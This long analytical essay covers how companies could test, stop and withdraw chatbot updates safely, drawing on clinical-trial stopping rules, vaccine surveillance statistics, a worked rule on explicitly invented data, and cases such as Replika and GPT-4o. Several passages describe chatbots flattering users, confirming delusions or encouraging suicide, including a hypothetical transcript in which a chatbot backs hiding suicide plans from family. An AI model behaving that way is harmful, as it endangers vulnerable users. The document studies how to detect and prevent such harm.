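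Koko's co-founder Rob Morris announced in January 2023 that people had rated the AI-assisted messages higher, but that the approach failed when people learned that AI had helped write them. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes him later explaining that each message carried a note saying it was written with Koko's bot. He also said that the test would be exempt from formal consent rules. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he explains that by "people" he meant himself and his team. No ethics board had reviewed the test. John Torous, a psychiatrist, told Gizmodo that people seeking such support are vulnerable and that companies should tell them more than usual. The reported results covered ratings and speed, which do not measure whether anyone felt better a week later.

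The argument for asking users first is that people have a right to decide whether to take a risk for someone else's research, and those in distress may be least able to notice that anything has changed. Agreeing to terms of service that hardly anyone reads is a poor substitute for consent. The opposing argument is that releasing a feature to everyone is also an experiment, because the company doesn't know what will happen and users haven't agreed to find out. Nobody asked students in 2004, for example, whether they would accept a risk to their mental health. A release to everyone also has no comparison group, so nobody learns what effect it had.

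That argument is convincing when a company would release the feature anyway and randomizes only who gets it first. It doesn't justify Facebook's emotion study, which changed people's feeds purely for research. It is also weaker if the company could have tried the feature on volunteers, as Koko could have.

Requiring everyone's consent can also skew the results, because people who agree to take part may differ from those most at risk. Ethics committees can waive individual consent in some trials, usually when the risk is minimal and asking everyone is impractical. A company could reasonably randomise the order of an ordinary release under those conditions, with independent review, a clear public notice and a way to switch the feature off. It should still get each person's consent before sending health questionnaires or consulting medical records, and a parent's consent too if the user is a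 child. A waiver would not be appropriate if the company already suspects that a feature worsens mania.

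## Stopping rules

A randomised rollout can show that an update is hurting people, but someone still has to act on the result, often during a launch. A complete stopping rule specifies a measure, a threshold, a schedule for checking the data, an action and a decision-maker.

In the earlier example of a memory feature, the limit might be a 10 per cent rise in conversations about self-harm at any weekly review, after which the head of safety would have 24 hours to switch the feature off. Omitting any part of the rule makes it easier to avoid stopping. For example, a manager can keep asking for another week of data if there is no schedule, and each team can assume that another is dealing with the problem if no decision-maker is named.

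### Four ways to stop

The mildest action is to pause expansion. Nobody new gets the update, but people who already have it keep it. A pause delays the company's rollout but does users little harm, so weak evidence can justify one. However, it protects fewer people the further the rollout has gone. OpenAI's GPT-4o update reached every user in two days, and a pause after that would have protected nobody.

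A company can also restrict a feature, as Microsoft did when it limited Bing conversations to five exchanges, or restrict a group of users, for example by removing a feature only from teenagers' accounts. Restriction works when the company knows what is causing the harm or who is being harmed.

A company can roll back an update without understanding the fault, but only if a previous version is still running and is safer than the new one. Withdrawing a product leaves its users with no version, so it calls for stronger evidence than the other three actions.

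### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers often treat a result as a finding if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, is below 5 per cent. This threshold is meant for a single test. If researchers test a harmless update five times, at evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 5 per cent is about 14 per cent.

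Five separate experiments would give a 23 per cent chance of a false alarm. The figure is lower here because each look includes the data from the previous ones, so a result that was unremarkable last week is likely to be unremarkable this week. The chance of a false alarm rises to about 19 per cent with ten looks and about 25 per cent with twenty. A company that kept checking forever would be certain to get one eventually.

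### Boundaries from clinical trials

Trial statisticians demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm across all looks stays near 5 per cent. The table gives the p-value that would stop a trial at each of five evenly spaced looks under the three best-known methods.

| Look | No adjustment | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
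| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 | About 0.05 |
| Chance of any false alarm | 14% | 5% | 5% | About 5% |

Pocock's boundary uses the same threshold at every look, which makes it the most likely of the three to stop a trial early. However, that threshold is strict enough that a p-value of 0.03 at the final look is not significant. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary makes stopping almost impossible at first but becomes less strict with each look, so its final threshold is close to that of a trial with a single look. Haybittle-Peto requires overwhelming evidence to stop at any look before the last, and it needs no special calculation. If the second look gave a p-value of 0.012, the trial would stop under Pocock's boundary but continue under the other two.

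Clinical trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. Researchers who stop early for benefit have to convince doctors outside the trial, and early results tend to exaggerate how well a treatment works. To stop for harm, researchers need only enough doubt that they can no longer fairly ask volunteers to continue. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial of hormone therapy after the menopause, used stopping rules that allowed a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly declaring a benefit and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly declaring a harm. It ended in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5, when the result for breast cancer crossed the boundary for harm and the overall risks appeared to exceed the benefits.

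The case for a looser harm boundary is even stronger for most chatbot updates. A woman who left the hormone trial might have lost protection against fractures, but someone who waits another month for a friendlier chatbot loses very little.

All these boundaries assume that old data stay the same. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the "anchoring assumption" and warns that drug and vaccine monitoring relies on it. In a chatbot rollout, the assumption would fail whenever a clinician changed a judgement about an earlier conversation, so a company should count a conversation only once its reviewers have settled on a label.

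### Counting events as they happen

A company watching for rare events may want to check the data after each one instead of at five planned looks. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a method for this, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War to save time in testing munitions. After each new piece of data, the test compares how well two explanations fit.

Suppose a company should have expected m events by now if its update made no difference, and k events have happened. The alternative explanation is that the update has doubled the rate, so that the company should have expected 2m. For events that occur independently, the probability of seeing exactly k is:

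No change: e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!

Doubled rate: e⁻²ᵐ × (2m)ᵏ ÷ k!

Dividing the second by the first leaves 2ᵏ × e⁻ᵐ, which is how many times better the doubled rate explains the data. Taking the natural logarithm turns this into a score:

Score = k ln 2 − m

Each event that happens adds about 0.69 to the score, and each event the company should have expected subtracts 1. Wald's test raises an alarm when the ratio reaches the test's power (the chance of detecting a real doubling) divided by its false-alarm rate. For 90 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, that threshold is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, which corresponds to a score of 2.89, the natural logarithm of 18.

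With 10 expected events, the score is 2.48 after 18 events and 3.17 after 19, so the alarm sounds at the 19th. With one expected event it sounds at the 6th, and with 20 at the 34th. Wald's test also has a lower limit, here −2.25. If the score falls to that limit, the company would conclude that the rate has not doubled and stop checking.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors vaccines using American health records, adopted Wald's test because its researchers wanted to check the data every week. In one trial on past records, they detected the bowel obstructions caused by the rotavirus vaccine after 2,589 doses, according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses before the CDC acted in 1999. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they were probably lucky too, because the vaccine caused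 only one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants and 2,589 doses would on average cause less than one.

### When the size of the harm is unknown

Wald's test requires the company to specify in advance the size of increase it wants to detect. If the company sets the test to detect a doubling of harmful events and they rise by only 30 per cent, the score falls on average, because "no change" is closer to the truth than "doubled". The same is true of any increase below about 44 per cent, and the longer the company watches, the more confident it will wrongly become that nothing has changed.

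Vaccine researchers therefore use a maximised version, MaxSPRT, which replaces the doubling with whatever increase best fits the data so far. For a rate r times the expected one, the score is k ln r − (r − 1)m. The best-fitting r is k ÷ m, which gives:

Score = k ln(k ÷ m) − (k − m), if k is greater than m, and otherwise 0

Choosing the best fit after seeing the data biases the test towards finding harm, so the alarm needs a higher limit. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, researchers calculate this limit before they start, using the false-alarm rate, the number of looks and the amount of data they expect at each look. If a company planned to watch continuously until the expected number of events reached 20, the limit would be about 3.63. At the point where 10 events were expected, the alarm would sound at the 20th event instead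 of the 19th, which is a small drawback given that the company doesn't have to guess the size of the harm.

The method has worked reasonably well on harms that researchers already knew about. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* summarises a study in which Brown and colleagues applied it to six years of records from about eight million insured Americans. It detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm about two drugs included as harmless comparisons. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes how researchers in South Korea later used the method for monthly checks on Covid-19 vaccines.

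Neither version helps if the expected number is wrong. In its early work, the Vaccine Safety Datalink found that an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier trials had shown. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that recorded seizures had been rising, most likely because data collection had improved. The newer vaccine looked worse because children received it later. A chatbot company that improved its crisis classifier halfway through a rollout could make the same mistake. Another refinement, conditional MaxSPRT, allows for uncertainty in a background rate estimated from past data, but it doesn't correct for later changes in that rate. Comparing the new version with a control group that uses the old one during the same weeks corrects for those changes.

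Online experimenters also have the problem that managers check results and stop experiments whenever they like. Always-valid tests allow for this by using a property of fair bets. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If an update is harmless, Wald's ratio behaves like the gambler's money, so an alarm set to sound when the ratio reaches 20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever going off, no matter how often anyone checks.

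Always-valid tests average the ratio over many possible sizes of harm instead of assuming one, so the expected ratio doesn't grow when there is no harm. MaxSPRT uses the size that best fits the data so far, which pushes the ratio up even without harm, so it needs a planned end. Optimizely, which sells software for online experiments, introduced always-valid tests in 2015. These tests usually take longer to reach a conclusion than a test with one planned look, but few companies have the discipline to look only once.

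### A rule for a chatbot update

Suppose a company has 40 million adult users a week. Its next update will make its chatbot warmer and let it bring up earlier conversations. The company plans to give the update to 1 per cent of users, or 400,000 people, for four weeks, then to 10 per cent for eight weeks, and then to everyone except a 5 per cent holdback. It writes this rule before the first stage:

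| | Grave event | Harmful replies | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | A death, suicide attempt, hospital admission or violent act after the chatbot encouraged it or discouraged the person from getting help | Harmful replies in 2,000 random conversations about distress each week | Average questionnaire score of 5,000 people with the update, compared with 5,000 without it |
| Threshold | One case | Score of 2.89, with 4 harmful replies expected a week | 0.05 standard deviations higher with the update |
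| Looks | Whenever a report arrives | Weekly | Months 3, 6, 9 and 12 |
| Action | Pause the same day; roll back if the new version is worse | Roll back within 24 hours | Pause, and restrict the feature responsible |
| Decision-maker | Clinician on call | Head of safety | Independent board |

The first trigger requires a death and a conversation in which the chatbot did something plainly wrong, but not proof that the conversation caused the death. A death alone isn't enough because, at 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, the company should expect about four suicides among 400,000 users in four weeks even if the update is harmless.

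The second trigger is Wald's test for a doubling in the rate of harmful replies. On the old version, clinicians judged one in 500 conversations about distress to contain a harmful reply, so four are expected in 2,000. Each week, clinicians read 2,000 conversations from the new version and 2,000 from people still on the old one, without knowing which is which. The old-version conversations show whether the background rate has changed. At five minutes each, the 4,000 conversations take eight or nine full-time reviewers.

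The dependence trigger divides the 5 per cent false-alarm rate equally among four looks, allowing 1.25 per cent at each. This is stricter than Pocock's boundary, but Pocock assumed that new data arrive between looks, and here the same 10,000 volunteers answer each time. With 5,000 people in each group, chance typically moves the difference between groups by 0.02 standard deviations. To set off the trigger at any look, the difference must be about two and a half times that, or 0.05 standard deviations.

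The rule also needs a gate. If the reviewers fall behind or too few volunteers answer, the rollout stays where it is.

### The rule on invented data

In the first three weeks the clinicians find more harmful replies than they expected:

| Week | Harmful replies | Total so far | Expected so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 10 | 24 | 12 | 4.64 |

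The alarm sounds in week 3, and the head of safety rolls the update back. An ordinary 5 per cent test would have raised the alarm in week 2, since chance would produce 14 or more events only about 3 per cent of the time, but it would also have raised more false alarms over a long rollout. If the update's users had about 40,000 conversations about distress a week, the 12 extra harmful replies in the sample represent about 240 in all. Reading twice as many conversations would probably have brought the alarm forward by about a week.

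The company finds that the chatbot had been bringing up users' old suspicions as if they were facts. It fixes this and starts again, and the number of harmful replies stays close to four a week.

In week 6 of the second rollout attempt, a woman reports that her brother is in hospital after a suicide attempt. The transcript shows the chatbot agreeing that he should keep his plans from his family. The clinician on call pauses the rollout that evening. Engineers then run the same conversation 50 times on each version. The new version repeats the fault 22 times and the old one 20 times, so a rollback would do little to protect users. The company corrects both versions, and the board lets the rollout resume.

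At month 3, people with the update score 0.012 standard deviations higher for dependence, a difference well within chance, and the company releases the update to everyone outside the holdback. The difference grows to 0.031 at month 6 and 0.058 at month 9, when it triggers the alarm. By then, 38 million people have had the update for about six months. Holding the rollout at 10 per cent until month 9 would have limited that number to 4 million, but delayed any benefit from the update.

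The rule would miss several harms entirely. If harmful replies rose by 30 per cent, there would be nearly 2,300 more of them a week across 38 million users, but the score would drift downwards. MaxSPRT would eventually detect an increase of that size.

A fault that begins late would also go undetected for some time. After 12 weeks with a total of 50 harmful replies, against 48 expected, the score would be about −13. If the rate then doubled, the alarm would take ten or eleven weeks to sound instead of about two. Never letting the score fall below zero, as some factories do when they monitor a production line, removes the extra delay but causes more false alarms.

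The dependence trigger is based only on averages, so it could miss a large effect on a small group. The company would need a separate panel of people it believes to be vulnerable.

The most serious gap is that the triggers miss deaths after conversations in which nothing looks wrong. If the update raised the suicide rate among 38 million people by 10 per cent, over 500 more people would die each year, and none of the three triggers would be met. Detecting this increase would require linking accounts to death records.

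### Who decides

In large clinical trials, this job usually goes to a data monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians from outside the company. Board members see the results for each group as they arrive, while the company and the doctors treating patients generally do not. A written charter sets the stopping boundaries and the meeting schedule. The company makes the final decision, but if it ignored the board's recommendation to stop, it would have to explain why to regulators, ethics committees and possibly a court.

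The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why outsiders should look at outcomes. Doctors in the 1980s gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. The trial admitted only people whose heartbeats had improved on the drugs. In 1989 its board recommended stopping both drugs. By the final count, 63 of the 755 people taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Someone who checked only heart rhythms would have thought the treatment was working, and a chatbot company that checked only its ratings might make the same mistake.

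A company's launch committee typically includes managers from product, engineering, safety and law. They know the system far better than outsiders and can meet within the hour. But some have spent months on the update, and all work for a company that wants to release it. OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o despite its own testers' unease. Even an honest committee can make this kind of mistake if it finds the reassuring numbers slightly more persuasive than the worrying ones.

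A monitoring board that meets every three months is too slow to stop a fault that reaches everyone in two days. Software, or any one of a few named employees, should therefore be able to pause a rollout immediately, but only the independent board should be able to restart it. The people with the most to gain from the launch then cannot override a pause, and a mistaken pause delays the rollout by a few days.

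### Outside auditors and the White House accord

No large AI company is known to have a board with that power over chatbot releases. The closest thing to one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board that receives the findings.

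The accord originally set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may therefore start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

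The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A firm might even audit controls it had helped design. Desai's company sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the criticism is correct. Financial auditing has had rules on independence for decades.

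The accord does little for vulnerable users so far. It names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems as risks, so a company could comply without measuring dependence or harmful replies. An auditor also has no power to halt a release. But an auditor with a wider brief could confirm that a company wrote its stopping rule before the data arrived, counted the events properly and acted on time. Outsiders currently cannot check any of these.

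### Gaming, false alarms and hunches

A company that knows its threshold can aim to meet it rather than to make the system safe. It could train the chatbot on the replies its reviewers mark as harmful until the wording is acceptable but the substance is unchanged, or it could narrow the definition of harm in week 2. A company can also pass a weak threshold without gaming it. Under Utah's two gates for psychiatric refills, a program that approved every request could have a 41 per cent chance of passing.

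These problems are reasons to write the rule carefully rather than omit it, since a company with no threshold can explain away any result. The company can lodge the rule with an outsider before launch, so that any later change is visible. It can keep at least one measure out of training and let the board choose some of the test conversations. Using several kinds of measure also helps, because it is harder to manipulate clinicians' judgements, a questionnaire and hospital reports at once.

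A company that released 12 updates a year, each with two statistical triggers set at about 5 per cent, should expect roughly one false alarm a year even if every update was harmless. Each false alarm would delay a launch and might lead the company to remove something users liked. If false alarms became frequent, staff would start looking for reasons to dismiss them.

The company can reduce false alarms, but users would then be exposed to a harmful update for longer. Cutting the false-alarm rate for harmful replies from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would mean raising the limit from 2.89 to 4.50. If the update had doubled the rate of harmful replies, the alarm would then sound about a week later on average. That delay might be worthwhile for a rollback that affects 38 million people, but not for a pause in the first stage, which has almost no downside. The company could therefore reasonably use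 a low limit for pausing and a higher one for rolling back.

Unquantified warnings, such as the GPT-4o testers' unease, are the hardest to include in a stopping rule. If every such doubt stopped a release, almost nothing would launch, because someone nearly always has one.

A stopping rule can still include a procedure for handling testers' hunches. For example, any of a dozen experienced testers could pause a release for three days by writing down what bothers them, and the company would have to spend those days turning the concern into a test. If a tester writes "It agrees with me too much," the company could run both the old and new versions through 200 conversations in which a simulated user is plainly wrong. If the new version agrees with the user no more often than the old one, the release continues. The company should also record which hunches proved right, to learn whose doubts to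 take most seriously.

Monitoring boards use statistical boundaries to guide their judgement. A board may stop a trial that has crossed no boundary if several small signs point in the same direction. It should be much more reluctant to continue a trial that has crossed a boundary for harm, and a chatbot company that continues past such a boundary should have to publish its reasons.

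## Harm caused by stopping

A stopping rule based only on the harm of continuing will trigger too readily. The example rule in the previous section had three triggers for harm from an update but none for harm from a rollback. Harm from stopping is also harder to detect. When someone dies because a chatbot they relied on is gone, there is no transcript of the kind that usually exists when a chatbot encourages a suicide, and probably nobody will connect the death with the decision to stop. Vulnerable users may lose the most, since they often have the fewest alternatives.

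### The antidepressant warning

In October 2003 the FDA warned that antidepressants might be linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18. It then pooled 24 trials, 23 of them sponsored by drug companies, according to *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients*. The trials included more than 4,400 children and adolescents, none of whom died. About 4 per cent of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent of those taking a placebo.

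Later analyses mostly found smaller differences. *The addition of fluoxetine to cognitive behavioural therapy for youth depression (YoDA-C)* cites one that found 3 per cent against 2 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance, and another that found 40 cases per 1,000 against 25.

The FDA's advisers were not unanimous, and the American Psychiatric Association feared that a warning would do more harm than good. The agency still required a boxed warning, its strongest kind, from January 2005, and extended it to young adults up to 24 in 2007, according to The Hospitalist. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely.

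*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) identified 34 studies of what happened after the warnings, 11 of which met its standards for research design. The Hospitalist reports that visits to doctors for depression fell by 20 to 40 per cent and antidepressant use by 20 to 50 per cent, while suicides and poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose abruptly. Only one study had examined whether doctors monitored patients more closely, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

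Soumerai believes the warnings may now do more harm than good, but the evidence for this is disputed. Nobody could randomise a national warning, so researchers compared trends over time. One of his team's studies, described by Psychiatric News, compared suicides among people aged 10 to 24 in 1990–2002 with those in 2005–2017. Opioids and smartphones spread during those years, among other changes, so it is hard to attribute a rise in suicides to a drug label. Poisonings are also an imperfect measure of suicide attempts because some are accidents.

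Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, reviewed the claims of unintended harm and concluded that the warning was justified. Wayne Goodman, who chaired the FDA committee behind the warning, and Eric Storch praised the review in a commentary but noted that the data behind its conclusions are mostly correlational (Goodman and Storch, 2020, *Duty to Warn*).

The evidence that the drugs raised short-term risk is stronger, because it comes from randomised trials. But the young people taking a placebo in those trials still saw clinicians regularly. A teenager who stopped going to the doctor after the warning lost both the drug and regular contact with a clinician, and the trials did not measure the effect of losing both. The FDA may have been right about the drugs and still have caused harm by warning people. Whether it did would be easier to judge if the agency had arranged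 from the start to measure how many patients lost treatment and what happened to them.

### Natalizumab: between sale and ban

Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, went on sale in the United States in late 2004. Three patients in trials developed a rare brain infection, and two of them died. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in February 2005, four months after its approval, according to *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis*.

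Withdrawing natalizumab deprived patients of an effective treatment. *Disease Modifying Strategies in Multiple Sclerosis* reports that, in a trial of 942 patients, the drug reduced relapses by 68 per cent and the risk of lasting deterioration by 42 per cent over two years. After a review of everyone who had taken it in trials, the FDA allowed it back on the market in June 2006, on condition that doctors and patients enrolled in TOUCH, a programme that informs them about the infection.

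Continued monitoring then showed who was most at risk. According to *Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics*, the infection affects fewer than 0.1 in 1,000 patients who have no antibodies to the virus that causes it. The risk rises to as much as 23 in 1,000 for patients who have the antibodies, have taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and have used natalizumab for more than two years. A permanent ban would have denied the drug to both groups. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises the programme because some doctors do not test for the antibodies and nobody has to report the result.

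A chatbot company could similarly limit a risky feature to adults who enrol through a clinician. This would suit a purpose-built chatbot better than a general-purpose one, whose users can open a second account or switch to a competitor. There is also no equivalent of an antibody test to screen for risk of chatbot-related delusions, although asking about a history of mania or psychosis would be a sensible start.

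### Replika's 2023 update

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide without warning. Chatbots that had acted as romantic partners now replied to advances with "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

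*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Posts with terms suggesting mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 (0.13 per cent) before the update to 63 of 9,721 (0.65 per cent) after it. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the figures count posts rather than people, and upset users had more reason to post, so they can't show what share of Replika's users became ill.

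In another experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. If it made their companion cold towards them, they expected to mourn at an average of 51 points on a 100-point scale. The average fell to 39 if they could go back to the old version, still far above the 16 among people who had the same option and an unchanged companion. An option to revert therefore seems to reduce the mourning people expect, but does not remove it.

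### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and soon restored it for paying users after protests. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these users had wanted more time to adapt and preferred the older model's warmth. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, giving 15 days' notice.

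OpenAI justified the decision partly by noting that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share is small partly because most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose it. If 200 million people used ChatGPT daily, 0.1 per cent would be 200,000 people. The company also said it had used feedback about GPT-4o to improve GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, so anyone who had moved to that model had to move again within four weeks.

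For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or a relationship with it. This finding helps explain why people objected, but it doesn't measure how many became unwell.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a user who credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression, and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) describes a Japanese user who had cried all morning. These anecdotes can't establish that the model had improved anyone's health or that its removal made anyone ill.

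*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* compares Reddit posts and reports that Replika's update produced more sadness and more signs of poor mental health than the launch of GPT-5. After both changes, these signs were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. Such users are probably a much smaller share of ChatGPT's users than of Replika's, but ChatGPT has so many more users that it could still have more of them.

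Eight months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, supporters were still asking it to release the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, so that the model could keep running without the company (量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026)). *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports similar complaints in November about the loss of a newer model. OpenAI should therefore expect some distress whenever it retires a popular model.

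### Reactions across 19 changes

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It identified 30 occasions when a company changed or removed a chatbot that people used for companionship, and measured reactions to 19 of them in about 7 million Reddit posts and comments. It compared each forum's posts in the 90 days before a change with those in the two weeks after, and used three unrelated forums to account for wider trends.

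After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5 per cent. If 10 posts in 1,000 had done so before, about 11 would do so afterwards. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 1 per cent to a rise of 25 per cent, so this result is uncertain. There is clearer evidence that suicidal expression increased more when a company removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a model or a form of intimacy, than when it made a lesser change. The difference in the odds was 46 per cent, with an interval from 10 to 91 per cent.

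These figures may exaggerate the usual effect, because the researchers included most changes only if users had complained publicly. Software also classified the posts, and it may have misclassified angry exaggeration as suicidal thoughts. Even so, the results justify treating the removal of a companion as a possible cause of harm, and a company should monitor a removal as it would a launch.

People can be upset to lose a chatbot that was hurting them, so their distress doesn't prove that it was good for them. A user whose chatbot confirmed a delusion may protest the most. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that withdrawal may be especially risky in such cases. Both continuing and stopping suddenly could be dangerous for that user.

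When Zhao and colleagues blocked ChatGPT users' access to AI for two weeks, loneliness fell slightly. But those users had volunteered and knew they would get access back, so the result is weak evidence of how permanently losing a companion affects someone.

### Does delay cost lives?

People who want chatbots released quickly can make this argument:

1. Many people in distress cannot get a therapist.
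2. The chatbot would prevent more deaths among them than it caused.
3. Without it, they would have no comparable help.
4. Each month of delay therefore costs lives.

The first premise is true in many places, but the second is unproven. The trials of therapy chatbots measured symptoms and were far too small to show an effect on deaths. In one survey cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 3 per cent of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. That would be a very large benefit if accurate, but the survey cannot show what those people would have done without the app, and it could not include anyone who had died.

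The third premise is often false for a new product. Someone waiting for a therapy chatbot can usually open ChatGPT, so they lose only the difference in benefit between the two. Users also have alternatives after many withdrawals. GPT-4o's users could use its successors, and Do and colleagues cite research in which users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, tried to recreate their companions on other platforms. The premise is more plausible for someone who trusts only one chatbot or cannot pay for another. It would also be plausible if every company responded to a lawsuit by making its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide.

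Suppose a million people without a therapist would use a new chatbot, and that 500 of them would otherwise die by suicide each year. Delaying the release by three months would lead to about 12 more deaths if the chatbot reduced suicides by 10 per cent, or about 12 fewer if it increased them by 10 per cent. The company doesn't know which effect the chatbot would have, so the delay is worthwhile only if it helps the company find out.

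Counting deaths for three months would not settle the question, because the total could easily vary by 11 through chance alone. But simulated conversations and a small supervised trial could reveal serious faults in that time. The argument is therefore a poor objection to a gate that requires a specific result, though it is a good one to a delay with no planned testing. It is also stronger against withdrawing a chatbot that people already depend on than against pausing the release of a warmer personality, which few people need urgently.

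### How to withdraw a chatbot

If a chatbot is encouraging suicide or violence, the company should stop that behaviour for everybody at once. If OpenAI had given users two weeks' notice before rolling back the flattering GPT-4o update, for example, it would have prolonged the harm. Where possible, the company should correct only the dangerous replies and leave the rest of the chatbot's manner unchanged. It can take more time over other withdrawals.

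Some experimental evidence supports giving users advance notice. An experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, found that people felt less loss when they knew in advance that an immersive interaction with an AI would end, particularly if they were strongly attached to it. However, losing a companion of two years is a much greater loss than the end of such an interaction. Do and colleagues found no clear link between notice and distress at the moment of a change, though signs of depression rose faster afterwards when users had not been adequately warned.

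Giving users practical help with a change also looks worthwhile. Loneliness rose more when the company offered users no way to export conversations, keep using the old version or otherwise manage the transition. These comparisons were not randomised, and only 8 of the 30 changes came with any such help, so it is unclear which kind works best.

Nobody appears to have properly tested gradual withdrawal. Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day before ending it for them in late 2025, but it had no comparison group that lost access all at once. Reducing chat time seems safer than slowly making the chatbot colder, since users may experience a personality change as rejection.

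A handover to human help is also untested, though the case for it is strong when someone's main source of support is about to disappear. Grow Therapy's coach can hand a user back to their own therapist. In its last weeks, a general-purpose chatbot could help the person choose a friend to contact or find a local service, and a company could offer heavy users a call with a counsellor. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong et al., 2026) proposes endings that direct people towards human connection, and reports that no major platform had deliberately designed one.

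A company can also withdraw a feature from new users before established ones, who have had longer to become attached. Replika eventually did something similar by restoring the old version only for people who had joined before February. But the order should depend on the harm. If dependence grows with use, established users are in the most danger, much as the risk from natalizumab rises after two years of use. The company could then close the feature to new users immediately and give established users a fixed end date and help until then.

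If the harm from a feature is not urgent, the company could randomly choose which established users lose the feature first. Comparing their sleep, loneliness and crises with those of established users who still have it would show whether the withdrawal was hurting people, in time to slow it down.
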